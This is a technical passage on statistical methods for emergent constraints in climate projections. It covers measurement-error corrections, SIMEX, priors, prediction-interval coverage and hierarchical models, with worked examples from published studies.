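Carroll and Ruppert argue in *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models* (1996) that users often estimate the ratio of the measurement errors but forget the residual scatter, or equation error, and that this omission typically makes the slope too steep. Manuilova found that Deming regression gave biased slopes in simulations of laboratory tests where other substances in the samples strongly affected the results. A model with a separate term for equation error worked properly.

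Orthogonal regression can also give the wrong slope when the noise changes but the assumed variance ratio $\lambda$ stays at 1. In Nijsse's synthetic ensembles, scatter and single-run noise had the same variance, so $\lambda = 1$ was right for single runs. Nijsse averaged each model's runs before fitting, which reduced the horizontal noise but not the scatter. The orthogonal slope therefore got worse as the number of runs grew, from 1.03 with one or two runs per model to 1.08 with 20, which matches the Deming formula's prediction for 20 runs.

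The size of the gaps can reveal missing scatter. If the weights are right, the terms in the sum should average about 1. In the example, they average 1.8 at the overcorrected slope of 2.5. *A Survey of Galaxy Kinematics to z ~ 1 in the TKRS/GOODS-N Field* describes the same symptom in a fitting routine common in astronomy, and reports that adding the scatter to the weights removed the bias. A user who does not know the scatter variance can add a trial value to the bottom of each fraction and increase it until the terms average about 1. In the example, this happens at the correct variance of 1, with a slope of 2.

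Simpson and colleagues' weights accounted only for internal variability, so this bias could have affected their total least squares slopes. In practice, those slopes were close to the ordinary least squares slopes.

### Adding noise to remove it

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) corrects for noise by first making it worse. Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, describe the steps:

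1. Add random noise with variance $\theta\,\text{var}(u)$ to every reading, which raises the total noise variance to $(1+\theta)\,\text{var}(u)$.
2. Refit the line, repeat many times with fresh noise, and average the slopes.
3. Do this for several values of $\theta$, typically between 0 and 2.
4. Fit a curve to the average slopes and extend it back to $\theta = -1$, where the total noise would be zero.

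In the slope-2 example, the average slope is 1.60 with no added noise, 1.33 at $\theta = 1$ and 1.14 at $\theta = 2$. The exact curve is $2/(1 + 0.25(1+\theta))$, which reaches 2 at $\theta = -1$.

For a straight line, SIMEX has little advantage over dividing by the reliability ratio. It is more useful when the relation is curved, such as the S-shaped curves that some forecasters fit to benchmark scores, because it only involves adding noise and refitting. It still requires the noise variance and the right curve for the extrapolation. Users often choose a quadratic, which Stefanski and Cook found tends to correct too little. A quadratic through the three slopes above reaches 1.94, close to the true slope of 2, but if the reliability ratio were 0.4 instead of 0.8, it would reach only 1.26.

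Standard SIMEX also assumes normally distributed noise. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) presents a version that works for other distributions.

### The price of a corrected slope

Dividing the slope by the reliability ratio increases its standard error by the same factor. A ratio of 0.8 multiplies the standard error by 1.25, and a ratio of 0.4 multiplies it by 2.5. These factors are minimums because they assume the ratio is known exactly. In the slope-2 example, the factor is about 1.4 instead of 1.25 if the forecaster knows the noise variance but has to estimate the variance of the readings from the ensemble.

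We can work out when the correction is worth this price. Let $s_b$ be the standard error of the OLS slope. The OLS slope is too shallow by $(1-\rho)b$ on average, while the corrected slope has no bias but a standard error of at least $s_b/\rho$. Adding squared bias to variance for each, the corrected slope has the smaller mean squared error only if

$$\frac{\rho\,|b|}{s_b} > \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

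The left side is the expected distance of the OLS slope from zero, in standard errors. At a reliability ratio of 0.8, it has to exceed 3.

With 20 models and a true slope of 2, the correction reduces the typical (root mean square) error in the slope from 0.48 to 0.34. But if the true slope were 0.5, with the same scatter and noise, the correction would raise the error from 0.23 to 0.26, and it would start to reduce the error only at about 48 models. For a target with an exact reading 3 units above the ensemble's average, an error in the slope shifts the prediction by three times its size, so with 20 models and a true slope of 0.5, the biased, uncorrected line would predict slightly better than the unbiased, corrected one.

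The temperature-variability constraint passes this test. Its OLS slope is 4.6 standard errors from zero, and the threshold is about 3.3 if we take the reliability ratio to be 0.83, which is the OLS slope divided by Nijsse's corrected slope. A researcher who wants the physical slope should therefore correct the OLS estimate.

When the target comes from the same population and has the same noise, the uncorrected prediction is already unbiased, so any random error that correction adds makes the prediction worse. Nijsse's simulations used targets of almost exactly this kind. The prediction error from orthogonal regression was about 10% larger than from OLS on single runs when the ensemble had 16 models, and nearly 20% larger when it had eight. Stefanski and Cook similarly note that, with SIMEX, a slight undercorrection can be better than a full correction because removing bias adds variance.

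## Error in the observation fed into the fitted line

Error in the target's own reading makes the forecaster read the fitted line at the wrong point, whereas noise in the ensemble's readings changes the line's slope. If the Earth's true $\Psi$ were 0.12 and the temperature record gave 0.13, a perfect line with a slope of 12.06 would still overstate ECS by 0.12 K. Adding climate models, or running them more often, does not reduce this error.

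### What the error contains

Part of the error comes from imperfect instruments and from gaps in the records across space and time. Williamson and colleagues describe filling the gaps by interpolation or calculating the models' values using only the places and times that have observations. Cox and colleagues tried the second approach and got much the same ECS. Records are also short, and because warm years tend to follow warm years, a century of temperatures carries less information than 100 independent values would.

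Several groups often publish data sets of the same quantity, and the differences between them give a rough estimate of the measurement error. But two satellite products can share a bias, which comparing them would not reveal. If the sources of error are independent, their variances add.

The rest of the error is internal variability. The real climate has only one run, so even perfect thermometers would give the $\Psi$ of that run, which differs by chance from the average over many runs. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) notes that even a 30-year average of a single run may not remove this chance difference. Researchers therefore use climate models to estimate its size. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that differences between runs of one model directly represent this irreducible variability.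 However, the estimate is right for the Earth only if the model fluctuates as much as the real climate does. That assumption is awkward here because $\Psi$ itself measures the size of the fluctuations, and its value differs between models.

Cox and colleagues gave the Earth's $\Psi$ a standard deviation of 0.016. This appears to be the spread of $\Psi$ across the 55-year windows in the record. The 83 windows between 1880 and 2016 overlap heavily, because the record is only about two and a half windows long. Overlapping windows give similar values of $\Psi$, so 0.016 may be too small. But the value fed into the line is the average $\Psi$ over all the windows, which should vary less than the $\Psi$ of any single window, so 0.016 may instead be too large. The figure is best treated as rough.

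### Averaging over the possible true values

Let $x$ now be the target's true predictor value and $z$ the reading. If we knew $x$, the fitted line would give us a distribution for the response, $p(y \mid x)$, with mean $a + bx$ and variance $\sigma^2$. We know only $z$, which leaves a range of possible true values with distribution $p(x \mid z)$. The prediction is an average over them:

$$p(y \mid z) = \int p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid z)\, dx.$$

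This assumes that once we know $x$, the reading gives no further information about $y$. The assumption fails if the same chance fluctuation affects both the reading and $y$, as in the Arctic warming example, where the predictor and response both depend on the past temperature.

A computer can do the averaging by drawing a plausible $x$, finding the height of the line there, adding a random amount of scatter, and repeating this thousands of times. For a straight line, we can also work out the mean and variance directly. The mean is the height of the line at the expected true value:

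$$E(y \mid z) = a + b\,E(x \mid z).$$

The variance has two parts. One is the scatter that would remain if we knew $x$. The other is the variance in the line's height caused by not knowing $x$:

$$\text{var}(y \mid z) = \sigma^2 + b^2\,\text{var}(x \mid z).$$

The slope enters as a square because an error of $u$ in the predictor becomes an error of $bu$ in the prediction. If the relation is curved, the local slope applies. On an S-shaped benchmark curve, even a small error in the score matters where the curve is steep, while a large error barely changes the prediction where the curve is flat.

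In the temperature-variability constraint, the observational error contributes $12.06 \times 0.016 = 0.19$ K. The scatter and the uncertainty of the line together have a standard deviation of 0.61 K. Adding the variances gives $\sqrt{0.61^2 + 0.19^2} = 0.64$ K, so the observational error widens the interval by 5%. The observational error would have to be about 0.05, three times its actual value of 0.016, to contribute as much as the scatter and the uncertainty of the line combined.

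### Counting internal variability twice

Whether a forecaster should add the target's internal variability depends on how they fitted the line. The scatter around an OLS line through single runs includes the noise in the models' predictors. If the Earth's record is as noisy as one model run, and the Earth comes from the same population as the models, this scatter already accounts for the Earth's internal variability, so the forecaster should add only the measurement error.

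In the example with a true slope of 2, the OLS line has a slope of 1.6 and a residual variance of 1.8, which gives the correct standard deviation of 1.34 for a target with the same noise. Adding $1.6^2 \times 0.25$ for the noise in the target's reading counts that noise a second time, which raises the standard deviation to 1.56 and makes the interval 16% too wide.

If the forecaster has corrected the slope and estimated the scatter around the true line, that scatter no longer includes internal variability. The error assigned to the observation must therefore include both internal variability and measurement error. Williamson and colleagues give a formula of this kind, which adds the two variances before multiplying by the slope.

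Cox and colleagues used OLS and one run per model, so some double counting is likely. Williamson and Sansom's reported standard deviations for the intercept and slope, and the correlation between them, imply a standard deviation of about 0.055 for $\Psi$ across the 16 models. With a reliability ratio of 0.83, a single run would have noise of about 0.023. That is larger than the observational error of 0.016 for the Earth, so internal variability alone could account for all of that error. Leaving out the observational error would narrow each side of the 66% range by only about 0.03 K.

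### The gain and the signal-to-noise ratio

The integral needs a distribution for the true value given the reading. Bowman, Cressie and colleagues (2018), in *A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints*, obtain it from Bayes' theorem, which combines the reading with a prior, meaning a distribution for $x$ before anyone looks at the reading. For the prior they use the spread of the climate models, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The reading is $z = x + n$, where $n$ is an error with variance $\sigma_n^2$. If everything is normally distributed,

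$$E(x \mid z) = \mu_x + G\,(z - \mu_x), \qquad \text{var}(x \mid z) = (1 - G)\,\sigma_x^2,$$

$$G = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2}.$$

The gain, $G$, sets how far the estimate moves from the models' average towards the reading. It is 1 for an exact observation, which moves the estimate all the way, and near 0 for a very noisy one, so the estimate stays close to the models' average. Bowman and colleagues write the gain as $\text{SNR}/(1 + \text{SNR})$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, $\sigma_x^2/\sigma_n^2$.

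The gain has the same form as the reliability ratio, but it uses the noise in the target's reading instead of the noise in the models' readings. If the readings are equally noisy, the gain equals the reliability ratio, and the calculation amounts to applying the true slope to the shrunken reading.

A forecaster can therefore also shrink the prediction twice by mistake, by applying the gain to a slope fitted to noisy readings instead of to the true slope. Bowman and colleagues have no separate term for noise in the models' own predictor values. Suppose a forecaster fits OLS to the noisy readings in the example, gets a slope of 1.6, takes the measured variance of 1.25 as the prior variance, and applies a gain of $1.25/1.5 = 0.83$. The prediction falls to 2.7, although the correct answer is 3.2.

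Putting the gain into the two formulas for the prediction gives

$$E(y \mid z) = \mu_y + b\,G\,(z - \mu_x), \qquad \frac{\text{var}(y \mid z)}{\sigma_y^2} = 1 - r^2 G,$$

where $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the mean and variance of the response across the models, and $r$ is the correlation between predictor and response. The second result follows because the scatter is $(1 - r^2)\sigma_y^2$ and the observational part is $b^2(1-G)\sigma_x^2 = r^2(1-G)\sigma_y^2$.

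The ratio on the left is the share of the models' original variance that remains after the observation. It depends only on the product $r^2G$, so a good observation can partly make up for a weak relation, and a strong relation can partly make up for a noisy observation. A correlation of 0.86 with an SNR of 1 narrows the prediction as much as a correlation of 0.61 with a perfect observation.

### The snow-albedo example

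Bowman and colleagues applied this to the snow feedback, using 25 CMIP5 models. The predictor is the change in albedo (the percentage of sunlight that a surface reflects) from April to May, divided by the change in temperature, over northern land outside the tropics. The response is the same ratio for the change in April values between 1980–1999 and 2080–2099. Both ratios are negative because albedo falls as the land warms.

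| Quantity | Value (% per K) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor across the models | −0.860 | 0.244 |
| Observed predictor | −0.87 | 0.04 |
| Response across the models | −0.905 | 0.317 |
| Response after using the observation | −0.916 | 0.170 |

The observation combines satellite measurements of albedo with temperatures from a reanalysis, a weather model's reconstruction of past conditions from measurements. The observation's error is about a sixth of the spread between models, so the SNR is $6.1^2$, or 37, and the gain is 0.97. The correlation is 0.86 and the slope is 1.11.

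Bowman and colleagues report that the 95% interval narrowed from (−1.425, −0.385) to (−1.25, −0.58) % per K. The first interval is actually a 90% interval, since it extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the mean. The 95% interval would be about (−1.53, −0.28). The constrained interval does extend 1.96 standard deviations on each side, so the observation cut the width by 46%, rather than the 36% implied by the published figures.

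The paper makes a second slip in reporting the remaining variance. With a correlation of 0.86, the formula gives a remaining fraction of 0.28 for this observation and 0.63 for a hypothetical one with an SNR of 1. The paper's text gives variance factors of 0.54 and 0.8, but these match the square roots of 0.28 and 0.63, which are ratios of standard deviations. The snow observation therefore reduces the variance by a little over 70% and the standard deviation by a little under half.

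Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from scatter between models. Observational error accounts for about 7% of the final variance, so a satellite measurement with no error would reduce the standard deviation only from about 0.168 to 0.162. The formula treats the averages, variances and correlation as exactly known, although they are estimated from 25 models. Accounting for their uncertainty with the usual prediction-interval formula would widen the interval to roughly (−1.28, −0.56), a bigger change than eliminating the observational error would make.

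### Whether the models should influence the estimate of the true value

Using the models as the prior is the disputed step. The main alternative is a flat prior, which treats every true value as equally plausible before the observation. The estimate of $x$ is then just the reading, with no pull towards the models' average:

$$E(y \mid z) = a + bz, \qquad \text{var}(y \mid z) = \sigma^2 + b^2\sigma_n^2.$$

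Most emergent constraints use a flat prior for the true value of the predictor, often without mentioning it. Cox and colleagues did so, although later papers describe their method differently. Bowman and colleagues write that Cox and colleagues had no explicit description of observational uncertainty, while Williamson and Sansom write that they integrated over it. The methods section of the original paper supports Williamson and Sansom. Cox and colleagues multiplied the distribution of ECS given $\Psi$ by a distribution for $\Psi$ from the temperature record, then integrated numerically over $\Psi$. They did not include a separate step linking the true $\Psi$ to its observed value, with a prior for the true value. Putting the distribution of the observation directly into the integral is equivalent to using a flat prior.

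The choice of prior hardly matters for that constraint. The average $\Psi$ of the 16 models was about 0.167, and the SNR was about 12. Using the models as the prior would move the estimate of the Earth's $\Psi$ from 0.130 to 0.133, and the central ECS from 2.80 to 2.83 K. With a very wide prior (mean 0.15, standard deviation 1), Williamson and Sansom got a 66% range of 2.19 to 3.41 K, compared with 2.2 to 3.38 K from a flat prior. We can't use the snow example to choose between priors either, because the observed value was almost identical to the models' average, so a prior centred on that average would barely move the estimate.

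With a noisier observation, the two priors lead to very different results. The table shows the share of the models' original variance that remains when the correlation is 0.86.

| SNR | Models as prior | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 3.22 |

With a flat prior, the remaining share is $(1 - r^2) + r^2/\text{SNR}$. At an SNR of 1 this equals 1 whatever the correlation, so the prediction is as uncertain as the raw spread of the models. A noisier observation makes the prediction more uncertain than if the forecaster had ignored it and used that spread. With the models as the prior, the prediction is never wider than their spread, however noisy the observation.

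Renoult, Annan and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for emergent constraints*, object to using the models as the prior because it assumes the ensemble is a credible prediction before anyone has compared it with observations. If the observation is very poor, or has no relation to the response, the method returns the spread of the models. It also cannot easily produce an answer well outside the models' range, even when the observation lies outside that range.

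Renoult and colleagues compared methods using the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the tropics were an estimated 2.2 ± 0.7 K cooler (5–95% range). In a combined ensemble from two generations of models, the models' 5–95% range for ECS was 2.0 to 4.5 K. Using the models as the prior gave 2.2 to 4.2 K, and OLS gave 1.4 to 4.6 K. Their preferred method, which instead puts a prior on ECS itself, gave 0.7 to 4.8 K. The relation between cooling and ECS was weak in this ensemble, so much of the narrowest range's precision came from assuming that the Earth resembles the models. The OLS range is wider partly because that calculation also allowed for uncertainty in the fitted line.

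The case for using the models as the prior is strongest when the target comes from the same population, because its reading should then be shrunk toward the models' mean. A flat prior is also hard to believe literally, because it gives negative values of $\Psi$ the same weight as positive ones, and a standard deviation cannot be negative. This does no harm when the observation is precise, but when it is poor, the prediction can include impossible values.

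The argument against using the models as the prior is that it requires an extra assumption. A forecaster who uses the line already assumes that the Earth's ECS relates to its $\Psi$ as it does in the models. Using the models as the prior also assumes that the Earth's $\Psi$ is a typical draw from the models' values. A physical theory can support the first assumption without supporting the second. This prior may also use the same data twice. From each modelling centre, Cox and colleagues chose the model version that best matched the observed warming since 1880, so their ensemble was not independent of the temperature record used to calculate the Earth's $\Psi$.

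In the slope-2 example, the SNR is 4, and a reading of 2 gives a 90% interval of 1.0 to 5.4 with the models as the prior, or 1.7 to 6.3 with a flat prior. The next table shows how often such intervals would contain the response over repeated readings of a target with a given true value, assuming the forecaster knows the true line and the noise exactly.

| Target's true predictor value | Models as prior | Flat prior |
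|---|---|---|
| 0 (the models' average) | 92% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 78% | 90% |

If targets come from the same population as the models, both methods' intervals contain the true value 90% of the time on average, and the models-as-prior intervals are slightly shorter. If the target is unusual, only the flat prior keeps its stated coverage. Its intervals are 5% wider, which seems a small increase for protection against the Earth being unlike the models. At an SNR of 1 they would be 29% wider, and at 0.25 they would be twice as wide.

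A forecaster can also choose an intermediate prior, such as one with the models' average but twice their standard deviation. In the example, this moves the central prediction for a reading of 2 from 3.2 to 3.8, close to the flat prior's 4. For a new AI model, which probably outperforms most of the ensemble, it would make more sense to also move the centre of the prior towards the scores of the most recent models.

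## Why least-squares intervals come out too narrow

The least-squares prediction interval has the right coverage when its assumptions hold. Published ranges are often too narrow, either because researchers left out part of the variance or because the models are fewer, more alike or more skewed by outliers than the formula assumes. Leaving out the residual scatter usually narrows the range most.

### Mistaking the confidence band for the prediction interval

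Some plotting programs shade the confidence band around a regression line by default, so it is easy to read a range for the Earth straight off the graph. But that range leaves out the distance between the Earth and the line. At the ensemble's average predictor value, the two standard errors are

$$\text{band: } \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{prediction: } s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}},$$

so the prediction interval is $\sqrt{n+1}$ times as wide as the band. With 16 models, a 90% band contains the response of a new case only 32% of the time. With 40 models the figure is 21%, and with 100 it is 13%. The mistake gets worse as the ensemble grows, because the band shrinks and the scatter does not.

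Experienced researchers make this mistake too. Simpson and colleagues list several emergent constraint studies that allowed for uncertainty in the intercept and slope but not for the scatter around the line. One is a 2016 study led by Simpson on how winter winds over North America will change. When Simpson and colleagues redid that calculation with the missing terms, the range widened.

### How much each part contributes to the Cox constraint

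The figures that Williamson and Sansom give for the temperature-variability constraint are enough to divide up its variance.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation (K) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Residual scatter | 0.59 | 84% |
| Observational error (12.06 × 0.016) | 0.19 | 9% |
| Height of the fitted line at $\Psi = 0.13$ | 0.17 | 7% |
| Total | 0.64 | 100% |

The next table shows how a 90% range for ECS changes when a forecaster leaves out parts of the full calculation. The last column gives the range's real coverage, assuming normal errors and that the full calculation is correct.

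| Included | 90% range (K) | Real coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.7–3.9 | 90% |
| Scatter and observational error | 1.8–3.8 | 89% |
| Scatter and line | 1.8–3.8 | 88% |
| Scatter only | 1.8–3.8 | 87% |
| Line and observational error | 2.4–3.2 | 49% |
| Line only | 2.5–3.1 | 34% |

Omitting the observational error or the uncertainty of the line reduces coverage by a percentage point or two. A 90% range that omits the scatter around the line contains the true value only about half the time. Cox and colleagues included the scatter, so their published range does not have this fault.

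### Ranges narrower than the spread of nearby models

Readers can check an interval using only the original plot, by looking at how much the responses vary among models whose predictor values are close to the observation. If a 90% range for the Earth contains the responses of only two of six such models, it leaves out some of the uncertainty.

Tapio Schneider in 2018 and Florent Brient in 2020 gave examples that fail this check. Simpson and colleagues described the ranges in these examples as "clearly too narrow when compared with model spread". Schneider and Brient discussed several possible causes, including a nonlinear relation, weaknesses of OLS, and the influence of a few poor models. Simpson and colleagues gave a simpler explanation, that the method left out the scatter and the internal variability of the response, which were larger than the uncertainty of the fitted line.

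Their own method splits the variance around the line into three parts:

$$\text{residual variance} = b^2\,\text{var}(u) + \text{var}(v) + \text{var}(\delta).$$

Here $u$ is the noise in a model's predictor, $v$ is the noise in its response, and $\delta$ is the real difference between models that the predictor does not explain. The method makes predictions by randomly sampling the regression line, the Earth's true predictor value, and the scatter. It first subtracts $b^2\,\text{var}(u)$ from the variance of the scatter to avoid counting the predictor's noise twice.

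They applied this to the Southern Hemisphere jet stream. Models whose winter jet is too close to the equator tend to predict a larger shift toward the pole. This relation explained about 61% of the variance in the predicted shift in CMIP5 but only about 25% in CMIP6, so a range that ignored the unexplained variance would have left out most of the variance in CMIP6. Across both ensembles, the models predict an average shift of 1.81° toward the pole by the end of the century. Using OLS with the observed jet latitude reduced the estimate to 0.35° toward the pole, with a 95% range from 2.8° toward the pole to 2.2° toward the equator.

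That range is so wide that even the direction of the shift is uncertain. It still implies an 88.5% chance that the shift caused by greenhouse gases will be smaller than the models' average. A hierarchical model that allows for noise in both quantities gave a range only about 12% wider than OLS did. For this constraint, including the scatter mattered far more than the choice of fitting method.

### Badly biased models

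OLS gives extra influence to models at the far ends of the plot. The leverage of model $i$ measures how far the fitted line at that point moves when the model's response changes by one unit:

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Suppose 19 models have unrelated predictors and responses, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A twentieth model is badly biased, with a predictor and response both equal to 6. Its leverage is 0.66, compared with an average of 0.1 for all 20 models. This one model creates a slope and correlation of 0.64, which would easily pass a standard significance test.

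For a target with a predictor of 2, the correct central prediction is 0, but the line gives 1.4. The 90% confidence band runs from 0.7 to 2.1, which excludes the correct value. The 90% prediction interval runs from −1.0 to 3.8 and would contain the response 84% of the time. Its coverage stays fairly close to 90% because the 19 ordinary models fit the tilted line badly, which increases the residual variance. When the response falls outside the interval, it is nearly always below it.

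Simpson and colleagues found a real case of this. In CMIP5, models with larger standing waves in the winter winds over the Pacific and North America predicted a bigger increase in rain on the west coast of the United States. Six CMIP5 models had larger waves than any model in CMIP6. Without those six, the correlation was no longer significant, and it was largely absent from CMIP6. Even with the six included, the full prediction range was almost as wide as the original spread of the models, so a researcher using it would not have been badly misled, unlike one who looked only at the correlation or only at the band.

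### Weighting models by how well they fit

An alternative is to skip the line and give each model a weight that depends on how close its predictor is to the observation $z$. A simple version is

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(x_i - z)^2}{2\tau^2}\right),$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The prediction is then the weighted spread of the models' responses. This does not assume a straight line, it automatically includes the scatter, and badly biased models get almost no weight. Brient chose a weighting method for these reasons.

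This method is weak when few models lie near the observation. A common measure of how many models a weighted average effectively uses is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. For the temperature-variability constraint, setting $\tau$ to the observational error of 0.016 would reduce the 16 models to about five, if their values of $\Psi$ are roughly normally distributed. Five models are too few to estimate the ends of a 90% range well. If the observation were two standard deviations from the models' average, the prediction would rely on roughly one model, and its range could be far too narrow. With the actual observation, doubling $\tau$ would raise the number from five to about nine, but only by giving more weight to models that match the observation less well.

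Regression avoids this problem by using distant models to help fix the line, but it assumes that the relationship stays linear out to those models. Simpson and colleagues preferred regression for their constraints. They also tried Brient's weighting method and reached the same broad conclusions.

How well a model matches the past may also be a poor guide to how well it predicts the future. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, point out that modelling groups can tune their models to match historical temperatures. A model could then get a high weight because it was tuned to the data used to judge it, without being any more accurate about the future.

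### Small ensembles

With few models, the residual standard deviation $s$, which is the largest part of the prediction's uncertainty, is itself uncertain. Its relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{2(n-2)}$, or 19% for 16 models. This agrees with the uncertainty of 0.12 K that Williamson and Sansom give for their estimate of 0.59 K.

The $t$ multiplier allows for this. The table shows what happens at the ensemble's average predictor value if a forecaster instead uses the large-sample multiplier of 1.645 and ignores the uncertainty in the fitted line.

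| Models | Correct multiplier for 90% | Coverage of $\hat{y} \pm 1.645\,s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.94 | 83% |
| 16 | 1.76 | 87% |
| 40 | 1.69 | 89% |

These losses are small compared with the loss from omitting the scatter. But the $t$ multiplier gives the right coverage only on average over many possible ensembles, and a researcher has just one. If the 16 models in that ensemble happen to lie 20% closer to the line than is typical, the nominal 90% interval will cover about 84%, and the researcher won't be able to tell from the plot.

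Some researchers use a bootstrap instead of the formula. They draw $n$ models at random from the ensemble, allowing repeats, refit the line, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the fitted lines estimates the uncertainty of the intercept and slope, even when some parts of the plot have more scatter than others. But this spread gives only a confidence band, which leaves out the scatter of individual models around the line. Simpson and colleagues correctly added that scatter separately after bootstrapping their lines.

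A bootstrap also cannot easily show that a relation depends on a group of models. Simpson and colleagues used an ensemble of 37 CMIP5 models, six of them badly biased. A random draw of 37 with repeats leaves out any particular model about 36% of the time, but leaves out all six biased models only about once in 700 draws. Simpson and colleagues removed the six deliberately, which is a much more revealing test.

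### Models that share code

Both the formula and the ordinary bootstrap treat every model as independent evidence. But modelling groups borrow code from one another, and many submit several versions of one model. If two versions share a cloud scheme that raises their ECS above the value the regression line gives for their $\Psi$, the second version adds little information to the first.

Suppose the ensemble consists of equal families of $m$ models, and the residuals of any two models in a family have a correlation of $r$. The variance of an average over all $n$ models is then

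$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)r].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey sampling, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective number of models. For 20 models in five families of four, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, so an average over the ensemble is about as precise as one over eight independent models. Even if the five groups kept adding versions of their models, the effective number would never exceed 10.

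The effective number of models depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. For the slope, the factor becomes $1 + (m-1)\,r\,r_x$, where $r_x$ is the correlation of the predictors within a family. If $r_x$ is also 0.5, the 20 models count as about 11.

In this example, the confidence band at the average predictor value should be nearly 60% wider than the formula gives, even if we know the scatter. The prediction interval is affected less, because most of its width comes from scatter. But the shared errors also pull the line toward each family, which makes the scatter look about 6% smaller than it is, and they make the estimate of the scatter less reliable. With these effects combined, I estimate that a nominal 90% interval really covers roughly 85%.

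Researchers rarely know $r$, so they use rougher corrections. Cox and colleagues used one model from each modelling centre. Simpson and colleagues averaged all the models from the same centre and checked that the jet stream correlation was still significant. Researchers using the bootstrap can resample whole centres instead of single models. AI models built by the same developer raise the same problem.

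The extreme case is an ensemble made by running one climate model with many different settings. *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints* (Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2021) explains that strong relations are easy to find in such ensembles because the same few settings control both the predictor and the response. Piani and colleagues (2005) found such relations in an ensemble too large for chance to be a plausible explanation, but the relations predicted the climate sensitivity of the CMIP models inaccurately. The thousands of runs all came from one model, so the relations they established did not necessarily hold for climate models in general.

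Sanderson and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in CMIP, and that a tight relation may sometimes indicate that the models all simplify a process in the same way. The design effect corrects only for errors that some models share, so an error common to every model needs a separate allowance for discrepancy.

### Correlations found by searching

A chance correlation produces a spurious slope and also makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the correlation of 0.77 among the 16 models of the temperature-variability constraint were due to chance. The residual standard deviation would be about two-thirds of the models' real spread in ECS, and the fitted line would spuriously shift the central prediction. At the Earth's value of $\Psi$, a nominal 90% interval would contain a new model's ECS about 70% of the time.

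The usual formula assumes that the researcher chose the predictor before seeing the data. Nowack and Watson-Parris argue that focusing on the best-performing constraints leads to overfitting, even when each has a plausible physical mechanism. They argue that the climate is so interconnected that people can find a mechanism for many correlations after the fact. They note that several constraints weakened or vanished from one CMIP generation to the next.

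### Testing intervals on models with known answers

Because the Earth's true ECS is unknown, researchers test the method on climate models. They remove one model from the ensemble, treat its predictor as the observation, predict its response from the other models, and check whether the interval contains its actual response. Repeating this for every model gives an estimate of coverage.

This leave-one-out test would quickly reveal a confidence band presented as a prediction interval, because a 90% confidence band would contain only about five of the 16 left-out values. Smaller faults are harder to detect. Even if the 16 tests were independent, the standard error of the measured coverage would be about 7.5 percentage points, so 90% coverage would be hard to distinguish from 83%. The test also cannot detect an error that all the models share, because the model standing in for the Earth has the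 same error.

O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*. They withheld everything after 2014 from 125 CMIP6 simulations and gave the rest to five research groups as if it were real observations. The groups used it to constrain projections based on the older generation of models, without knowing which simulation they had. Their methods included weighting models and rescaling the simulated warming, so this tested constraints in general, not OLS. O'Reilly and colleagues then compared the projections for 2041–2060 with the withheld data.

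For summer temperatures in Europe, the constraints generally made the central predictions more accurate, but the ranges were mostly too narrow both with and without them. O'Reilly and colleagues measured this with the ratio of a projection's spread to its typical error, which should be about 1. If errors are normal and centred on zero, a ratio of 0.7 means that a 90% range covers about 75% of cases. Some methods brought the ratio closer to 1, while one made it worse in northern and central Europe. Combining all five methods gave better-calibrated ranges than any single method in those two regions, but the combined range was far too wide in the Mediterranean, where one method had performed badly. The constraints did not improve projections of rainfall.

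O'Reilly and colleagues remark that substantial overconfidence "cannot really occur" in leave-one-out tests. The spread and the errors come from the same collection of models, so they roughly match. In the harder test, some of the CMIP6 simulations warmed more than any of the older models, as the real Earth might. This test may still be too easy, because several of the CMIP6 models, unlike the Earth, are direct descendants of models in the older ensemble.

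## Hierarchical models fitted to repeated climate simulations

A hierarchical model uses one set of equations to describe the noise in each run, the line fitted across climate models and the error in the real observation, and estimates everything together. With separate corrections, a researcher has to choose a noise variance, correct the slope, adjust the scatter and avoid counting the same noise twice. A hierarchical model handles these steps automatically, but its results still depend on the equations the researcher chooses.

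### The layers

Suppose climate model $i$ has $m_i$ runs. Each run gives a reading $w_{ij}$ of the predictor, which scatters around the model's true value $x_i$:

$$w_{ij} \sim N(x_i, \sigma_u^2).$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "follows the distribution", and $\sigma_u^2$ is the noise variance of a single run. If the response is noisy, its readings need a similar equation.

The next layer contains the emergent relationship. It connects the true values and not the readings:

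$$y_i \sim N(a + b x_i, \sigma^2).$$

This is the usual regression equation, except that $x_i$ is unknown. The variance $\sigma^2$ contains only residual scatter, because the first equation accounts for the noise in the predictor.

Another equation describes how the true predictor values vary across the ensemble:

$$x_i \sim N(\mu_x, \sigma_x^2).$$

Finally, the real climate has a true predictor value $x_*$, a response $y_*$ and a single observation $z$:

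$$z \sim N(x_*, \sigma_n^2), \qquad y_* \sim N(a + b x_*, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\sigma_n^2$ has to include both measurement error and internal variability. The last equation also assumes that the Earth follows the same line as the models, with the same scatter.

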